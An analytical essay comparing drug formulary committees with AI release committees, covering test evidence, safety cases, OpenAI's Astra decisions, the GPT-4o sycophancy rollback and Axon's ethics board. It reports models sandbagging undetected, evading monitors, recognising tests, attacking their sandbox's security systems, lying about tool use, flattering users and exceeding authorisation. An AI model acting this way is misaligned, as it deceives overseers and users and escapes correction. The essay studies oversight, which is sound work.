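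The checklist requires the proposer to show that a drug belongs on the formulary, replacing the assumption that every licensed drug belongs there unless someone finds a reason to keep it off. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose two trials show that the blood thinner improves a laboratory value, but nobody has compared it with the existing drug. With no evidence that it is better or worse than the existing drug, the committee would add it under the old assumption but leave it off under the checklist.

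Schiff and colleagues respond to the objection that this is biased against new drugs and their manufacturers by saying that manufacturers already have a legal and ethical duty to produce evidence that their products are safe and effective. That is a good answer to a manufacturer, but it is less convincing to a patient who may have to wait for a useful drug. Schiff and colleagues accept that doctors underuse some good drugs, but say that many of these are generics already on the formulary. They think the committee should counterbalance advertising, patients' demands and clinicians' lack of time.

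They had no data on whether the checklist would keep out drugs that later prove highly valuable, and they list this among the things to study. It is probably the most important question about the burden of proof. No one had systematically tested the checklist's effect on decisions or patients either. A professional body for managed care pharmacy put an earlier version into its standard template for manufacturers, which suggests that people in the field found it useful but not that it improves decisions.

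The case for putting the burden of proof on the proposer looks stronger for AI models than for drugs. A patient whose last treatment has failed may not be able to wait six months, while most people who want a new model can keep using the old one. Some can't, such as security staff who need the new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do, but a committee could give them early access without releasing the model to everyone.

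### What the members talk about

Four of the people who worked on the checklist later helped to measure what drug committees discuss. Schiff, Tripathi and colleagues (2019), in *Drug formulary decision-making*, recorded three committees for a year. The committees considered 24 proposed additions over 26 meetings. The researchers divided the transcripts into 1,093 segments and coded each by topic.

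Efficacy came up most, followed by need, the practicalities of using the drug, and cost, with some variation between hospitals. All three committees spent roughly half as much time on safety as on efficacy, and substantially more time on logistics than on safety. The discussions followed no standard method, varied from drug to drug, and sometimes went off on a member's tangent.

This is much better evidence than the experienced participants' impressions from 2012, and it agrees with them. But the researchers already believed that these discussions were unsystematic, which may have affected how they read the transcripts. Time is also an imperfect measure of attention, because a good monograph may have answered the safety questions before the meeting, and the FDA had already reviewed the drugs. A discussion about which wards can store a drug may prevent more accidents than reviewing the trial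 data again.

The lack of method is harder to excuse. The committees discussed drugs at length, averaging about 45 segments per drug, but what they discussed depended on who was in the room and what occurred to them.

The evidence was often worse in the Chilean public hospitals. *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals* quotes one committee member who called it "normally weak, very weak". Some pharmacists said doctors supported applications by writing "because I need it" on the form. When asked where the scientific articles came from, every applicant and pharmacist mentioned drug company representatives. A chief pharmacist called the representatives' papers "very useful".

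Members there also had trouble judging the evidence they did receive. They didn't feel able to challenge a specialist from another field, so they mostly discussed cost, which everyone could understand. If a drug was already widely used through exceptional purchases, the committee sometimes added it without discussing the evidence.

The interviews date from 2008, and only seven of the 14 hospitals the researchers approached took part. Pharmacists at those seven thought highly of their committees, so the other hospitals may well have had worse ones. AI committees should be wary of the same tendency to stick to familiar topics. If only one member understands biological weapons, the others may spend the meeting on the launch date and the wording of the announcement.

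### What a capability test can establish

Automated tests give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and count how many it completes. In red-teaming, experts from inside or outside the company try to get dangerous help from the model or make it misbehave.

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into 12 of 20 systems, it can break into at least those 12. It may have failed on the other eight because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, or because it refused to help or deliberately did badly. After release, millions of people can look for better ways to use it, and some will be more patient than the testers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound and allows for a safety margin.

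A model's success on a test can show that it is dangerous, but its failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, which is what the committee usually wants to know. OpenAI does use some tests to rule out a dangerous capability. This makes sense if the test is easier than the real task, because a model that can't exploit a known flaw is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. But it works only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. A committee should ask how long they spent, which tools they gave the model and whether they tested a version without its usual refusals.

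OpenAI calls its final decision on a threshold a "holistic judgment". Some judgement is unavoidable because no single test is conclusive. The danger is that people who want a release can find a flaw in any test with an inconvenient result, and they may be right, since most tests have flaws.

The company could limit this discretion by having the committee write down, before testing, which results would change its mind. It could also record each time the committee set aside a test score, and whether that made release easier or harder. If nine out of ten such decisions made release easier, the committee is probably making excuses. OpenAI says it has sometimes used its discretion cautiously, by treating a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it was.

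The committee has very little evidence to judge for some risks. In May 2026, OpenAI described its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, and thought monitoring after release might work better than tests beforehand. That may be true, but a committee could then approve a model without knowing much about how well it manipulates people.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines all this evidence into a single argument that the model is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples, and proposes using them in both AI companies' own rules and government regulation.

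For a model that is good at hacking, the main claim might be that its release won't make serious attacks on well-defended systems much more likely. The company could support this with smaller claims that the model refuses harmful requests, that other software catches most of those it doesn't refuse, and that staff can close an attacker's account before much damage occurs. Each of these needs its own evidence. A reviewer who doubts that staff can react in time can explain which part of the argument then fails.

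A safety case is a better basis for a decision than test results alone, because the company has to explain why the results show that the model is safe. It also places the burden of proof where Schiff and colleagues want it. But people who write safety cases, like those who write manufacturers' dossiers, are trying to prove a point. A committee should appoint someone to argue the opposite case and give that person access to the same data.

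### The decision on Astra

The decision on the Astra model is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI published much of its evidence. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI was right to treat its results as a lower bound and act without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

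Better evidence followed within weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, all in the same widely used software. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

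Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that took control outside the browser's protected area when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company concluded on 1 September that Astra qualified. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems, so the company seems to have resolved any remaining doubt in favour of caution.

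The case for releasing Astra was harder to make. OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, with no prior standard to measure them against. It considered the risks that people would use Astra for attacks and that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%.

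The real risk is probably much lower, because other safeguards apply when the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers risky. But attackers learn from their failures, so repeated attempts aren't independent. The committee needs to know how often a persistent attacker gets past all the safeguards together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adapted to Astra's answers over many attempts. This is closer to what a committee should want, but the test didn't include the other safeguards.

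To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave each model very difficult hacking tasks and left it an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. How much Astra's result shows depends on the number of tests. A model that never fails in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for a model that performs millions of tasks. Readers of the system card needed to know from the first day that the absence of failures in OpenAI's tests didn't establish that Astra was reliable in other settings, but OpenAI added that warning six days after release.

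Some of the evidence was unfavourable, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra could do badly on a test without detection when researchers told it to, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mostly when people had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that the model broke fewer rules overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

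That is only partly reassuring, because monitoring is supposed to catch the cases in which good behaviour fails. Astra's good behaviour seems to have become more reliable while monitoring has become less effective. Because Astra can hide that it is deliberately performing poorly, its failures on other capability tests are also weaker evidence that it lacks those capabilities.

When OpenAI released Astra, it limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is similar to a drug committee restricting a drug to specialists. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block ordinary users' legitimate work by mistake, even when it had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

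The evidence clearly led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to impose limits that cost it money and annoyed customers. But neither the August nor the September announcement mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so an outsider can't tell whether the group pressed for any of this or endorsed what executives had already decided. Strong evidence supports the finding that Astra was dangerous. The finding that its safeguards were good enough is plausible, but OpenAI could have made it much easier to check by publishing a full safety case.

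### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than with real users. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. The model classified almost all the material from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations.

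OpenAI tests new models on real conversations. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off just before the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will behave badly after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

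After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was. They have checked about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the simulation predicted ten bad replies per 100,000, the true figure might be 15.

The largest errors were much worse. Some models had used a web browser as a calculator while telling the user they were searching. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. It did so 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and they think they can fix those differences.

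The method's value depends on what the committee would otherwise use.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common, when its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases; OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13 |
| Predicting GPT-5.4's rates, against the usual difficult prompts | Simulation was closer for 6 of 9 behaviours |
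| Predicting GPT-5.4's rates, against assuming that nothing would change | Simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, with no overall advantage |
| The same comparison, only for behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Simulation was closer for 8 of 11 behaviours |

The simulation was elaborate, yet it did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. But that assumption is useless for spotting a change, and a committee meets mainly to find out what has changed. The simulation seems good enough to help the committee choose where to look, but not to settle whether a risk is acceptable.

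OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If people send a model a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen 1,000 times a day, and the simulation would probably miss it. A committee therefore still needs red-teaming for rare and severe harms. The forecasts also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and users may behave differently once a new model can do more.

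OpenAI also used 120,000 records of earlier work to simulate its own staff using GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A result like this should lead a committee to ask what benefits the new model offers to offset the increase.

The method's best feature is that people can check its forecasts afterwards. If staff tell a committee that a model will rarely lie about its tools, the committee can compare that prediction with the real rate a month later and decide how far to trust the staff's next forecast. Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

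### The GPT-4o update

Better tests don't help if the committee gives the wrong evidence too much weight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

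The review had looked thorough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and separate safety tests that could block a release. Experts talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

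OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update, but some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. Daily return had become an important measure of success for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep users talking and praised them excessively.

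The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without putting it in a formal report. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than its own account suggests. A warning that names a problem the company's own principles forbid should be harder to overrule than a vague feeling.

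The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings, among other measures, to judge the A/B test. If a model is trained to win approval, high approval afterwards shows that the training worked, but not that the answers are good for anyone, because flattery would produce the same result. Neither the automated tests nor the A/B test could detect this problem, so they weren't two independent reasons for confidence.

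Daily visits are a convenient substitute for measuring real benefit, like the laboratory values that Schiff and colleagues' checklist covers. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them.

OpenAI also put the burden of proof on the testers who had doubts. By its own account, it asked whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It could have asked whether the update's advantages were large enough to justify ignoring those flags. People were already using the model, and this was the latest of several updates to it, so they would have lost very little if testing had taken another week or two.

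A week would probably have been enough to test the new version for sycophancy. After the release, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A tester could have tried twenty bad business ideas on the old and new versions in an afternoon. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

This is easier to say in hindsight. Expert testers may often feel that a model is slightly off, and most of those feelings may be false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised concerns about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. A company that records such concerns can learn how seriously to take the next one. Until it has that record, it should at least give testers time to devise a test for what seems off.

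OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

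The first of these is the most important, because it gives testers' objections a formal role in the decision, but it is also the hardest to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that had favoured HH remained. But in 2026 OpenAI made Astra pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it internally, so it has extended blocking tests at least as far as internal use.

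OpenAI's account of the decision uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the people who made it. A drug committee's minutes would normally show who was present and what they decided. Such a record would let OpenAI check whether the tone team attended and whether anyone asked what the objection was about.

### Six sets of questions for a model release

An AI committee could use the same six domains as the drug checklist, with different questions.

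| Domain | What a drug committee asks | What an AI committee could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Need | What is wrong with the drugs we already have? | What can people do with this model that they can't do with the current one? What would they lose if we waited a month? |
| Efficacy | Did the trials measure something patients care about? | Do our results show that the model helps people, or only that they like it and come back? Did we train it on the same signal we are using to judge it? |
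| Safety | How many people have taken it, and for how long? | How hard did testers try to bring out dangerous abilities? Could the model recognise the tests? How often does a persistent attacker get past all the safeguards together? |
| Misuse | Will advertising or patients' demands lead to overuse? | Who would want to use it for harm? Could ordinary users come to depend on it? Which uses will our own marketing encourage? |
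| Cost | Is the extra benefit worth the extra expense? | What will the safeguards cost to run, and will we still pay for them if use doubles? Who suffers if they fail? |
| Decision process | Who supplied the information, and what is missing? | Who wrote the summary? Which staff disagreed, and why? Would another test change our decision? |

The questions about need may be the least familiar to an AI company, which usually assumes that people want a better model. They matter because a committee can't decide how much risk to accept without knowing what benefit to expect. An update that makes a chatbot slightly more popular should have to meet a stricter safety standard than one that helps hospitals fix dangerous software.

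A hospital pays for the drugs its committee approves, whereas an AI company pays to make its own product safer and may want to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring models during training and testing added about 20% to the computing cost of running them. A committee that approves a model because of its monitoring should find out whether anyone can switch the monitoring off to save money.

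Nobody will be able to answer all these questions before a launch. Schiff and colleagues see unanswered questions as useful, because they show where evidence is missing and the committee should be careful. An AI committee could go further and require a written response to each gap. If nobody knows how a model behaves in conversations that last several hours, for example, the committee could order a test, limit the length of conversations, or accept the risk and give its reasons. Whoever wants the release would then have to address the gap, and the testers who noticed it wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous.

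## Whether a committee can refuse

A committee can read good evidence and reach the right answer but still change nothing if someone else makes the decision. The effect of its refusal depends on who can ignore it and what consequences they face for doing so.

### Advice, vetoes and overrides

Some committees can only advise, so whoever is in charge can release a model over their objection, as OpenAI's chief executive can when the Safety Advisory Group objects. Others have a veto that stops the release unless someone senior formally overrules it. If a veto is binding, nobody in the organisation can go ahead until the committee changes its mind.

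Leadership can release a model over a committee's objection whether the committee has an overridable veto or only gives advice. But leadership can ignore advice, whereas a veto holds up the launch until a named person overrules it, and that person will have to explain the decision if something goes wrong. The company can also make overriding harder. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors could need the same voting majority as the committee had, so if three-quarters of the committee refused a release, three-quarters of the directors would have to vote to allow it.

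Binding vetoes are rare. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding. A separate organisation can have a contract with the company, but if the company breaks it, the worst legal consequence is having to pay. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post. They expected many companies to resist creating a similar board.

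How binding a committee's advice is depends partly on the consequences of ignoring it. A committee with no formal power can still create consequences, for example by publishing an objection or threatening to resign. Employees can threaten to leave too, and shareholders can complain. Most of these threats work only if people outside the committee can find out that it objected.

### Two committees for one drug list

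American insurers hire companies called pharmacy benefit managers to run their formularies. Drug makers pay these companies rebates in return for a good place on the list. According to *Insulin* (2021), a staff report by the US Senate Finance Committee, the drug maker Sanofi offered CVS Caremark rebates of 2% to 4% for preferred placement in 2013, and by 2018 its rebates were as high as 56%.

Express Scripts, another of the largest managers, splits the decision between two committees. A drug committee of outside physicians and pharmacists judges the clinical evidence and can require a drug to be on the list, keep it off, or make it optional. A second committee, made up of company employees, chooses among the optional drugs, largely by what they cost after rebates.

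This makes sense because clinicians who never see the rebates can't let them affect how they read a trial. And the second committee can't add a drug that the clinicians have excluded. But the clinicians' approval only allows a drug to be added. If they find several drugs equally acceptable, the second committee decides on financial grounds which one patients can easily get.

In November 2021, the manufacturer Viatris announced two versions of the same insulin. Five pens cost $404.04 under the brand name Semglee and $147.98 unbranded. Express Scripts put the expensive version on its largest formulary and the cheaper one on a different formulary. The clinical committee had no medical reason to prefer either, but the choice affected what patients paid if their share of the bill depended on the list price.

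In a 2024 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, accused Express Scripts, CVS Caremark and Optum Rx of systematically excluding cheaper insulins in favour of ones with high list prices and large rebates. The companies rejected the accusation, and a complaint presents only one side's case. Express Scripts settled in February 2026 and agreed to stop preferring the expensive version of a drug over an identical cheaper one on its standard formularies.

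An AI company could end up with the same arrangement without planning it. Suppose a safety committee reviews two versions of an AI agent, one that asks the user before it spends money or deletes files and one that doesn't. The committee considers both acceptable but the first much safer. Product executives then release the second because customers find the questions annoying. The committee's main finding has had no effect, even though nobody overruled it.

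The committee could prevent this by ranking the options or attaching conditions to the riskier one. Executives who chose the lower-ranked version would then have to give their reasons in writing. The committee should also be wary of calling an option "acceptable" when it means "acceptable if there is no better choice".

### What an approval rate can hide

Counting a committee's refusals can be a misleading way to find out whether it can refuse. The following example illustrates this using only invented inputs.

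Suppose that 10% of proposals are unsafe (*p*), and that the committee refuses 80% of the unsafe ones (*s*) and mistakenly refuses 5% of the safe ones (*f*).

Approval rate = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 87.5%

Unsafe share of approvals = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ approval rate = 0.02 ÷ 0.875 = 2.3%

With no committee, 10% of releases would be unsafe. This committee cuts that by more than three-quarters while approving seven proposals out of eight.

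Now suppose that teams learn what the committee asks and withdraw 70% of their unsafe proposals before filing them. Call this share *w*. Of every 100 proposals, seven disappear and 93 remain, three of them unsafe. The same formulas apply, with a lower value for *p*:

New *p* = *p*(1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *pw*) = 0.03 ÷ 0.93 = 3.2%

The approval rate rises to 92.6%, and the share of approvals that are unsafe falls to 0.7%. The committee does more good than before, although the higher approval rate makes it look more like a rubber stamp.

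| Invented committee | Approval rate | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 10% |
| Refuses 80% of unsafe proposals and 5% of safe ones | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| The same committee, after teams withdraw 70% of unsafe proposals | 92.6% | 0.7% |
| Refuses one proposal in eight by drawing lots | 87.5% | 10% |

The last row shows that a fair number of refusals doesn't mean a committee is useful either. A committee that decides by drawing lots has the same approval rate as the useful one, but its approvals are as likely to be dangerous as if there were no committee.

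A small number of decisions makes this worse. If each decision is independent, the chance that a committee refuses nothing in *n* decisions is its approval rate to the power *n*. For the useful committee, the chance of ten approvals in a row is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, so such a run is only weak evidence of a rubber stamp. The chance falls below 5% only after 23 decisions, which would take a company with five major releases a year more than four years.

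### Refusals that become approvals

Most refusals by real committees aren't final. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Guidelines Review Committee checks the organization's health recommendations twice, first as a proposal and then as a finished guideline. Porgo, Ferri and Norris (2018), in *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, examined every first submission from 2014 to 2017.

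| Decision on first submission | 85 proposals | 88 finished guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.7% | 26.1% |
| Conditionally approved | 37.6% | 42.0% |
| Not approved | 17.6% | 31.8% |

This committee clearly does not approve everything automatically, but how strict it looks depends on when its approvals are counted. By mid-January 2018, it had approved 34 of the 47 proposals and 58 of the 65 guidelines that it had not approved outright the first time. This brought its overall approval rate to 85% for proposals and 92% for guidelines. Most of the documents still waiting dated from 2017, so the final rates are probably higher.

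The revision process between the two counts matters more than either count. The staff who had written a document had to revise it and answer the committee's comments point by point. The chair and the committee's secretariat usually checked the changes if approval was conditional, but a document the committee had not approved went back to a full meeting. The delay was typically only a month or two, and most documents needed just one more submission.

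It is harder to say how much the guidelines improved. Porgo and colleagues call the process "rigorous", and their figures show that it was demanding, but they didn't compare the quality of guidelines before and after review. Every proposal the committee sent back had a problem with the groups of people who would work on the guideline, but the researchers put badly chosen groups and badly described ones in the same category. Some staff may have had to find different experts, while others may only have had to rewrite a paragraph. All three researchers had ties to WHO, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

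The committee also found that it was refusing some things too late. If the people writing a guideline have conflicts of interest, nobody can fix that after they have agreed their recommendations. In 2017 the committee began requiring its secretariat to check the guideline's writers and their interests before they met to write the recommendations. AI companies also have flaws that can't be fixed late in the process. If a model has seen the answers to a safety test during training, a reviewer who discovers this just before launch can reject the result but can't get an uncontaminated one from that test.

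An AI company that wants to show its committee matters could publish the committee's decisions on first submissions, what changed before approval and how long approval took. It could also publish how many proposals teams withdrew and how often leadership overrode the committee. Withdrawals are the hardest to count because a team that drops an idea early may never tell anyone why.

### Planted test cases

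None of these figures measures *s*, the share of unsafe proposals that a committee catches, because nobody knows for certain which of the real proposals were unsafe. One way to measure *s* is to submit deliberately unsafe proposals.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, did this to research ethics boards, which must approve most studies on people before they start. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how the office invented a company and a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc. The plan was to pour more than a litre of the gel into patients' abdomens after surgery. Its made-up specifications resembled those of products that the FDA considers a significant risk.

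Investigators sent the plan to three boards, and two rejected it on safety grounds. The third, Coast IRB, approved it, and its records described the gel as "probably very safe". The application falsely stated that the FDA had cleared the device, and Coast hadn't checked. Coast was a business that reviewed studies for a fee, so it had some reason to keep applicants happy. It closed within months.

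Three boards are far too few to estimate how many others would have failed. The result is still damning for Coast, because the other two boards saw the problem in the same papers, so Coast can't blame a clever forgery.

A company could estimate *s* directly by planting cases regularly. A precise estimate would take time, because a committee that caught eight out of ten planted flaws could still plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The company should also plant some sound proposals to measure *f*, because a committee that refused everything would catch every planted flaw.

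Altering the documents for a real model would be easier than inventing a model, since an AI company's reviewers know what their colleagues have built. Someone could edit a draft safety report to omit that testers had only an hour with the model, or to claim that a filter covers all customers when it covers only those using the app. Another option is to give new members the file from an old release that went wrong, with the names removed. The board's safety committee or an outside evaluator could keep the list of planted flaws and reveal them before anyone acted on the reviewers' decision.

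Members may resent being tricked, and the exercise takes time they need for real cases. It also tests only whether they notice a problem. A reviewer who spots every planted flaw may still give in when the chief executive wants to launch next week. To find out whether reviewers hold firm under that pressure, we have to look at real disputes.

### Axon and the armed drones

Axon, which makes the Taser and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board was "not to formally approve particular products". Jeremy Gillula, a board member, said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that the board couldn't force Axon to do anything and that its power was "the ability to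 speak".

Even that power had limits. Members signed agreements not to discuss products still in development, and they had to stay silent about any product Axon dropped. In practice, Axon let them discuss what they wanted with journalists. But a board that relies mainly on publicity is in a weak position if the company decides what can be made public.

For several years Axon's AI ethics board seemed to work. It spent a year on face recognition, concluded that the technology wasn't reliable enough for body cameras and asked Axon not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. When members resigned in protest, they also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They had little reason to flatter the company at that point, although they may have wanted to believe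 their years on the board had been useful.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) is the former members' account of what followed. The board spent more than a year on the proposal and narrowed it to the use it found most convincing, in which police would send a drone where they might otherwise have to shoot someone with a gun. It wrote a long list of safeguards, including a lock that would stop the weapon firing until a supervisor agreed. The board then voted eight to four against letting Axon try this in a small pilot, even with every safeguard in place.

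The majority wasn't obviously right, though what happened next had little to do with which side was. American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and the four who supported the pilot thought the drones could prevent many such deaths. The eight who opposed it mostly doubted that police forces would obey the safeguards.

Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons, Axon announced that it was developing armed drones to stop mass shootings in schools. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated drones in schools or proposed safeguards for them. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, "begged" the chief executive, Rick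 Smith, not to go public without the board consultation that Axon's own operating principles required.

Nine of the twelve members resigned. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected more to how Axon had rushed ahead without them this time. Smith had just announced the product without waiting for their report, yet Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that he called it "unfortunate" that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

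The members' vote hadn't kept Axon from announcing the project, but their resignation led the company to halt it, at least for a while, on the day their statement came out. They could resign only once, and by September 2022 Axon had a new advisory council, which it described as independent but put under one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

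In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. It had not shipped any armed drones by its 2022–2023 annual report. The resignations may have delayed them, but Axon also described the idea as an early concept, so it may not have had a product to ship.

The same board, with the same formal powers, changed one decision and failed to change another. We can't be sure why. Axon may have had less to lose in 2019, because it could give up face matching and still sell its cameras, whereas Smith had been promoting armed drones since at least that year, when he argued for them in a book. If so, Axon took the board's advice when it had little to lose and ignored it when the chief executive cared about the answer. A formal veto would have made the most difference in the second case.

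Axon could have kept the board advisory and still avoided much of this with a rule requiring it to wait a fixed period after receiving the board's written reasons before announcing a product. Thirty days would have been enough for the board to point out that it had never looked at schools. After hearing the objection, the company could still have gone ahead.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the release, hours after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the news. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI did so because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than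 its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorised and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that the company can refuse a release. The decision was expensive and badly timed, coming the day before the company's annual developer event. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also points out that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which counts against the suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful.

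OpenAI's decision isn't evidence that a committee refused, because nobody has published who inside the company made it. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI appears to have made it without any outside authority. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone they designate makes this decision, so one of them most likely made it, but that is an inference from the rules. Jain explained the decision in public, but she may only have recommended it or been the right person to answer journalists' questions.

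The public evidence fits three explanations for why the model was not released. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, and leadership may have agreed. Jain's staff may have seen the results and dropped the model before the group met, though the group might still deserve some credit if the staff expected it to object. Or executives may have decided that a model that lies about its work would embarrass them in front of customers.

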